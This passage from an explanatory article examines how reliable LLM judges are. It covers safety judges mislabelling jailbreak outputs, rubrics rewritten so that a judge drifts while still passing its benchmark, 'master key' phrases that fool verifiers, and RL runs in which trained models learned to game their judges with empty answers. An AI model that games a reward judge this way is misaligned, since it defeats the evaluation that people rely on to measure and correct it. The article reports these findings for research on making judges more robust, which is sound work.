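The pattern differs between datasets. The researchers could test whether a predictor trained on one dataset also worked on another in only two of 20 combinations, because the other datasets used incompatible labels. In those two, chance-corrected agreement was 0.157 and 0.109, well below what the predictor reached on the dataset it was trained on. This means much of what the predictors learned was specific to one dataset, and a judge that learned the same patterns would lose much of its agreement on new data.

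If the raters did favour length, MT-Bench has the same flaw as the skin images with ink marks. A judge trained to match the votes would agree with them more often if it used length, and more votes of the same kind would reinforce its reliance on length. The master keys are different, because ordinary labels give a judge little training signal about how to score an empty answer.

### Judges checked on ordinary answers and used on unusual ones

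Safety researchers use judges to decide whether a model's response complies with a harmful request. They usually check these judges against human labels on a fixed test set, where agreement is high, and then use them on responses obtained by attacking the model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four such judges under these conditions. People labelled 6,642 responses from four open models, obtained by five methods ranging from simply asking to automatic search. On a sample of half harmful and half harmless responses, the judges were right only slightly more often than random guessing would be.

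Moving the cut-off between "harmful" and "harmless" wouldn't have helped much. For one judge on one model's responses, the AUC was between 0.48 and 0.64, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Using several judges didn't solve the problem either, because they were often wrong about the same responses. On several kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the human labels.

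The comparison with a coin toss is misleading, though, because the researchers saved labelling effort by showing people only responses that a different judge had already marked as harmful. People considered 1,437 of these 6,642 responses (22%) harmful, so most of the sample consisted of that judge's mistakes.

Suppose the filtering judge marks 100 of 1,000 responses as harmful, 22 of them correctly, and the other 900 are harmless. A second judge that gives the same verdicts is right about 922 of the 1,000, but only about half of a sample of those 100 with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Accuracy near 50% in the study may therefore mainly reflect mistakes the four judges share with the filter.

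The results for simple requests support this suspicion. The prompts were not altered, so the responses should have been closest to those on which developers check their judges. But the responses from one model, Llama-3.1-8B, were among the hardest to judge, and one judge was only 45% accurate on them. The study is better evidence that safety judges share systematic errors than that attacks cause those errors.

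Its most useful finding for the sampling argument is about repeated attempts. Researchers often count an attack as successful if the judge marks any one of many responses as harmful. If a judge wrongly marks a share $f$ of harmless responses and the attack produces $N$ of them, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

if the errors are independent. With $f$ at 0.1% and 1,000 responses, this is about 63%. Such a judge would be right about 99.9% of harmless responses, but most attacks on this scale would look successful even if none of them worked. Nobody has to aim at the judge's weak points for this to happen, because searching through many ordinary outputs for a particular verdict also finds the judge's rare errors.

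In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the method that relied most on repeated sampling had the highest reported success rate but the lowest rate after correction for false alarms.

Picking the best of several answers is a milder case, since the judge may choose an answer it overrates. Zhu cites a study by Landesberg in which a judge's overall agreement with people poorly predicted how well it picked the best answer.

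### The same benchmark score under different instructions

The eight judges in the earlier table differ in size, training and sometimes prompt, so many things could explain why they treat master keys differently. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, kept the judge model fixed and changed only its rubric, the written criteria in its prompt. They then compared its verdicts with a fixed reference, such as human preferences, on two sets of answers. Developers check the judge on the first set, called the benchmark, and want to use it on the second, called the target.

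Let $\mathrm{Agr}(R; D)$ be the judge's agreement with the reference on set $D$ under rubric $R$. The researchers looked for a new rubric $R'$ that meets two conditions:

$$\mathrm{Agr}(R'; \text{benchmark}) \geq \mathrm{Agr}(R; \text{benchmark}) - \epsilon$$

$$\mathrm{Agr}(R'; \text{target}) < \mathrm{Agr}(R; \text{target}) - \tau$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance and $\tau$ is the size of drop that counts as drift. A judge that has drifted still passes its check but has become worse where people will use it. When choosing the final rubric, the researchers were stricter than the first condition and required the rubric to do at least as well as the original on benchmark answers they had set aside for this purpose.

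The experiments used four pairs of benchmark and target datasets, two about helpfulness and two about harmlessness. In one pair, both datasets contained human preferences about safety but came from different collections. Accuracy on the target fell by up to 9.5% for helpfulness and 27.9% for harmlessness. The new rubrics read like natural refinements of the criteria, so a reader might not notice a problem.

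This is the clearest evidence here that benchmark agreement doesn't determine which standard a judge applies. The model and the answers stayed the same, and agreement on the benchmark hardly changed, but verdicts outside the benchmark shifted consistently in one direction.

The study doesn't show how often this happens by accident. An automatic search produced the rubrics, using a small labelled sample of the target to find wordings that would do damage there, whereas a developer trying to improve a rubric has no such aim. Checking against several benchmarks, adding example verdicts to the prompt and combining several judges each reduced the drift without removing it.

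### When agreement is enough

Agreement with human raters is still useful for ranking ordinary models by their average score. D'Amour and colleagues describe a held-out test as a kind of contract that guarantees a model's average performance on future data from the same source, and such a ranking comes close to what the contract covers. If 1 in 1,000 of each model's answers is empty, a judge that accepts 66.8% of the empty answers adds about 0.07 points to every model's score and leaves the ranking unchanged.

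AlpacaEval's rankings closely matched Chatbot Arena's even though its judge wrongly favored the null model's text, because no ordinary model writes anything like it. More common errors may not change the rankings either, as long as they affect all the models about equally.

An overall agreement rate averages over all the models, but a ranking depends on the differences between them. Suppose a judge marks answers right or wrong and errs on 6% of each model's answers. If its errors all favour one model and all count against another, the measured gap between the two could be off by 12 percentage points. Real errors will usually cancel partly, but the top models on a leaderboard are often only a few points apart. To rank them, researchers need to measure agreement separately for each model, and again when a new model writes noticeably differently.

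A judge may also miss a property that doesn't matter for the task. Chen and colleagues accept that a judge that overlooks stronger claims may still be good enough when people aren't trying to measure the strength of claims. Similarly, a judge that follows either Rule A or Rule B can be used to find which of several models is best at arithmetic, if all the models state their answers.

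## What do training against a judge and repairing it reveal?

A model trained against a judge moves towards whatever the judge accepts. If a worthless kind of answer earns more reward than a real attempt, the model will tend to learn it, provided it sometimes produces such answers. Training therefore tests the judge on answers that nobody picked in advance. How easily an error goes away when the judge is repaired, and what replaces it, is also evidence of what caused the error.

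### The run that revealed the master keys

Zhao and colleagues discovered the master keys when a training run went wrong. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from the web. The model wrote four answers to each question. Qwen2.5-72B compared each answer with a reference and output YES or NO, which became the reward.

During training, the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 other questions. It answered 94.26% of them with just "Thought Process:" and another 3.00% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." Thirteen phrases of this kind made up over 99% of its outputs. The judge marked about 90% of these outputs correct.

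Some simple arithmetic shows why training would favour such phrases. Let $p$ be the share of questions the model gets right when it tries, and $f$ the share of empty openers the judge accepts. If the judge makes no other mistakes, a real attempt earns $p$ on average and an opener earns $f$. Once the model sometimes stops after an opener, training favours openers whenever

$$f > p$$

With $f$ at about 0.9, real attempts earn less reward than openers unless the model is right more than nine times in ten. If $f$ were 0.12, a model that solved half the questions would lose reward by switching to openers, although openers would still earn more on questions it could never solve. Whether a run collapses therefore depends on the trained model as well as the judge.

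### An exploit that nobody designed

An attacker can try any text, however unlikely a model is to write it. The text that fooled GPT-4 on AlpacaEval was written by a person who had studied the judge's form. But training can only reinforce answers that the model has already produced. This run involved about 120,000 answers, so the inputs that the judge wrongly accepted must have been common enough, and close enough to the model's ordinary outputs, for the model to produce some by chance. The same phrase also had to work on most questions, or the model wouldn't have used it to answer nearly all of them. Both facts count against an isolated failure, so this exploit is stronger evidence than a hand-built exploit that the judge computes the wrong concept.

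One collapsed run doesn't show how common collapse is. Zhao and colleagues wrote about this run because it collapsed, and they compare it with one that didn't.

Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment 20 times, ten with problems from MATH and ten with problems from GSM8K, using a different random seed each time. In each run, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 500 maths problems with Qwen3-30B as the judge. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly approved at least 200 of its 8,000 answers. Five of the ten MATH runs and three of the ten GSM8K runs collapsed.

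This standard is much milder than the word "collapsed" suggests, since 200 answers are only 2.5% of a run. On GSM8K, the number of wrongly approved answers ranged from 25 to 5,629 across runs with the same judge, problems and starting model. A single clean run is therefore poor evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

Of the 13,190 answers that the judge wrongly approved in these twenty runs, 88% were empty. So training against a different judge led to almost the same exploit as in Zhao and colleagues' run, a response with no answer in it. But all the models involved belong to the Qwen family. The worst run alone also produced 5,629 of the wrongly approved answers, so the 88% mostly reflects a few runs.

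### Fixed tests and training can disagree

Li and colleagues also trained the small model against two specialised judges. The middle column of the table shows the share of MATH problems on which at least one string from their automatic search fooled the judge.

| Judge | Fooled by at least one string | Collapsed training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 5 of 10 |
| Omni-Judge | 99.4% | None |
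| General-Verifier | 0% | 5 of 5 |

Omni-Judge did very badly on the fixed test, but the small model trained against it did not learn to fool it. Most of the strings that fool Omni-Judge contain special chat symbols, and the model never happened to write them. Omni-Judge rejected the empty and wrong answers that the model did write.

By contrast, none of the strings worked on General-Verifier, but in training it wrongly approved about half of all the answers. Many of these were the truncated answers that it completed itself before approving.

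A list of strings tests a judge only on those strings, and training tests it only on answers the trained model can reach. A stronger model may also gain less from exploiting the same flaw, as the comparison of $f$ and $p$ suggests. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B against the original Qwen3-30B judge, it still exploited the judge, but less often than the smaller model did. Three runs produced 96, 164 and 191 wrongly approved answers. No run reached the threshold for a collapse, and on average 85% of the approved answers in a run were right.

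### When the judge's score rises and quality falls

These collapses are extreme cases of an older problem, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences. Then they optimised a language model's answers against a small reward model and scored those answers with the large one. The large model's scores for the answers rose at first and then fell, while the small model's scores kept rising.

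When the optimisation consisted of picking the best of many answers, a simple formula described the large model's score:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original ones, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement, and $\beta$ is how quickly the improvement wears off. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting value at $d = \alpha/\beta$. Larger imitations had a smaller $\beta$, so their scores remained reliable at larger $d$.

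The fall in quality is more informative than the gap between the two scores. If the small model's errors were random noise, picking the answers it scores highest would partly mean picking answers it overrated by chance. Quality would then rise less than the small model's score, but under Gao and colleagues' assumptions about the noise, it would never fall. They expect the fall to come mainly from answers unlike those the small model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may go on rewarding length past the point where length helps.

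Quality can also fall without a judge. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have found the same rise and fall when a model learns directly from preference data, without any reward model.

Recent studies find the same pattern when language models are the judges. In rubric-based training, a judge checks an answer against a list of criteria, and the reward is the weighted share that it marks as met. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge's score kept improving while a separate measure of quality rose and then fell. On HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult health questions, the gap between the two widened from 29% to as much as 44%. On ResearchQA, the separate measure fell 22 points from its peak.

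The paper argues that the model was exploiting the judge, because a merely biased judge would shift the quality curve by a constant without bending it. This is true of a bias that adds the same amount to every answer's score, but many biases depend on the answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for this by treating the judge's score as real quality plus bias and noise, much as in the earlier formula. Reward hacking then means that training increases the bias while real quality stays level or falls.

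On this account, even a small bias in a judge can greatly lower the quality of a model's answers when the model is trained against that judge. Suppose a judge gives up to 10 points for quality and 0.1 points for each paragraph. Quality decides nearly every comparison between ordinary answers, but a model that learns to write 200 paragraphs earns 20 points for length alone. Falling quality under training therefore shows that the judge has a systematic flaw, though the flaw may be only a small part of its standard.

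The flaw may be in the rubric rather than the judge. If a rubric asks an answer to mention side effects, a judge that passes a long and useless list of them has applied the rubric correctly. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs such defects before training begins.

To separate judge errors from rubric defects, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the training judge and a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) grade the same answers by the same rubric. Any defect in the rubric affects both scores, so a gap between them points to the judge. This comparison can't reveal errors that the panel shares with the training judge.

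### Teaching a judge to reject an unfinished answer

Zhao and colleagues tried to repair the judge's weakness with more training data. They started with the 160,000 graded answers that other researchers had used to train Multi-sub RM, the specialised judge that had already rejected most master keys. They then had GPT-4o-mini answer 20,000 of the questions step by step and kept only the first sentence of each answer, typically a statement such as that the solver needs to find the mode, median and average of some donations. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as wrong, checked that none was one of the ten master keys, and trained two judges, both called Master-RM, on the combined data.

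| Judge | Average false positive rate, master keys | Worst rate | Kappa with people | Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 | 80.2% |
| Multi-sub RM (7B), 160,000 ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 | 82.5% |
| Master-RM-7B, with 20,000 first sentences added | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 | 84.4% |
| Master-RM-32B, same data | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 | 86.8% |

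Master-RM-7B agreed with people about as well as Multi-sub RM did, so it didn't become resistant by rejecting more of everything. The repair also transferred to inputs unlike the new examples, which were English opening sentences. On NaturalReasoning, Multi-sub RM accepted a blank space 11.5% of the time, while Master-RM-7B accepted one 0.1% of the time.

But most of the improvement over plain Qwen2.5-7B came without the first sentences, though Multi-sub RM's different prompt may have contributed. Adding the first sentences helped mainly on NaturalReasoning, where the average fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the other four sets, the average was already 0.1% or lower.

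Li and colleagues later tried their own strings on Master-RM. At least one string fooled it on 2.25% to 9.63% of problems, depending on the question set. For Multi-sub RM, the range was 2.25% to 10.77%, so the 20,000 added examples gave almost no extra protection against these strings. Something the two judges had in common, such as the ordinary grading examples, probably protected them both. When the strings followed a stated wrong answer, they fooled neither judge.

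### Hardening Qwen3-30B

Li and colleagues repaired Qwen3-30B similarly, by training a small set of added weights in one pass over 10,000 examples. Half the examples required the judge to accept a correct answer that followed messy introductory text. The rest required it to reject strings from the search, ordinary wrong answers, and strings placed inside plausible solutions. They then repeated the training experiment with the repaired judge.

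| | Original judge | Hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs, MATH | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Collapsed runs, GSM8K | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Wrongly approved answers per run, MATH (median) | 168 | 40 |
| Wrongly approved answers per run, GSM8K (median) | 86 | 17 |
| Trained model's accuracy, MATH | 15.4% | 19.0% |
| Trained model's accuracy, GSM8K | 6.2% | 12.8% |

The GSM8K collapses alone are weak evidence, because if three of twenty runs were going to collapse whichever judge was used, all three would be in the original judge's group about 10% of the time. The number of wrongly approved answers is stronger evidence, since a difference as consistent as the one on GSM8K would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. Across both datasets, wrongly approved empty answers fell from 11,594 to 74.

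The accuracy figures are approximate, because the software counted an answer as correct if the reference appeared anywhere in the text.

Hardening didn't prevent every breakdown. In two of the hardened MATH runs, the answers still shrank to an average of under 30 words. In one hardened GSM8K run, the model ended up writing nothing, even though the judge had wrongly approved only 68 answers. The training method is probably unstable with such a small model, and this may also have contributed to some of the original collapses.

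### Was the right distinction within reach?

One reading of the repairs is that the judges already had what they needed to tell an answer from no answer, but weren't using it. The repairs took little work. Before hardening, Qwen3-30B accepted at least one string found on models from other families on 98.3% of problems. Afterwards it did so on 0.4%, while still accepting 99.9% of correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected the master keys on arithmetic without any training once the question was left out.

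The other reading is that the judges learned to reject only the types of string used in the repairs, rather than answers without content in general. Omni-Judge's results fit this reading better. After hardening on strings found on models from its own family, it rejected all of those strings. But strings from other families fooled it on 32.3% of problems, slightly more than the 30.4% before the repair. Nearly all the failures on one question set came from a type of string missing from the training examples. When Li and colleagues sorted the same examples into nine types and gave each type equal weight, the rate fell to 10.0%.

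The two judges may differ because their errors had different causes. Omni-Judge mostly misreads special symbols, and it may have to learn each type separately. If Qwen3-30B's errors come from comparing the wrong things, learning to check whether the response states an answer would remove most of them at once. Two judges aren't enough to establish this.

In a second search, Li and colleagues found 3,954 strings that the first had missed, and at least one of them fooled the hardened Qwen3-30B on 10.25% of problems. A problem counts as a failure if any of these strings succeeds, so the rate can be high even if each string rarely works. If the strings worked independently, each would need to succeed only about once in 37,000 tries to produce the 10.25% figure. A few of them probably work much more often. Still, failures this thinly spread look more like ordinary fragility than the original judge's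 failures did, since it accepted "Okay," on 87% of GSM8K problems.

The first reading is therefore more plausible for Qwen3-30B on maths problems. The original judge still followed a different rule, regardless of what it could have learned with a little more training.

A repaired judge may also have learned a new surface rule. Master-RM's added examples were all single opening sentences, so it might reject text that reads like an introduction without checking whether an answer is missing. A good test would be a long response that discusses the problem sensibly but never answers it. The hardened Qwen3-30B can't simply be rejecting short responses, because its training included brief ones that it had to accept.

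### Measuring construct sensitivity before and after

Rejecting an empty answer is only a small part of judging correctness. Researchers could better decide between the readings by measuring the judge's construct sensitivity, $R$, before and after the repair, using edits unrelated to the repair examples. They could take correct solutions and change only the final number, or replace each one with a sound solution to a slightly different problem. They would also need rewordings that don't change the answer, to measure invariance, $S$. A judge that had only become stricter might reject more of the altered answers, but it would probably reject some of the harmless rewordings too.

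If the repair made the judge check responses more carefully in general, $R$ should rise on these edits while $S$ stays about the same. If the repair only taught the judge to reject empty answers, the judge would treat the altered solutions as it did before. The test would work best on edits that the original judge often missed, because a judge that already scored near the top on both measures would have little room to improve.

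Zhao and colleagues and Li and colleagues assess their repairs mainly by false positives, acceptance of correct answers and overall accuracy, none of which measures $R$ directly. Master-RM-7B's accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard is 1.9 points higher than Multi-sub RM's, so the added examples don't seem to have damaged its grading of difficult answers. But that score combines many kinds of case, so we can't tell from it whether the judge became more sensitive to small changes in an answer. Chen and colleagues argue that methods for raising a judge's agreement, such as combining several verdicts or refining the rubric, have no predictable effect on $R$. They also point out that a low $R$ matters in training because a model can exploit any difference that its judge doesn't detect.
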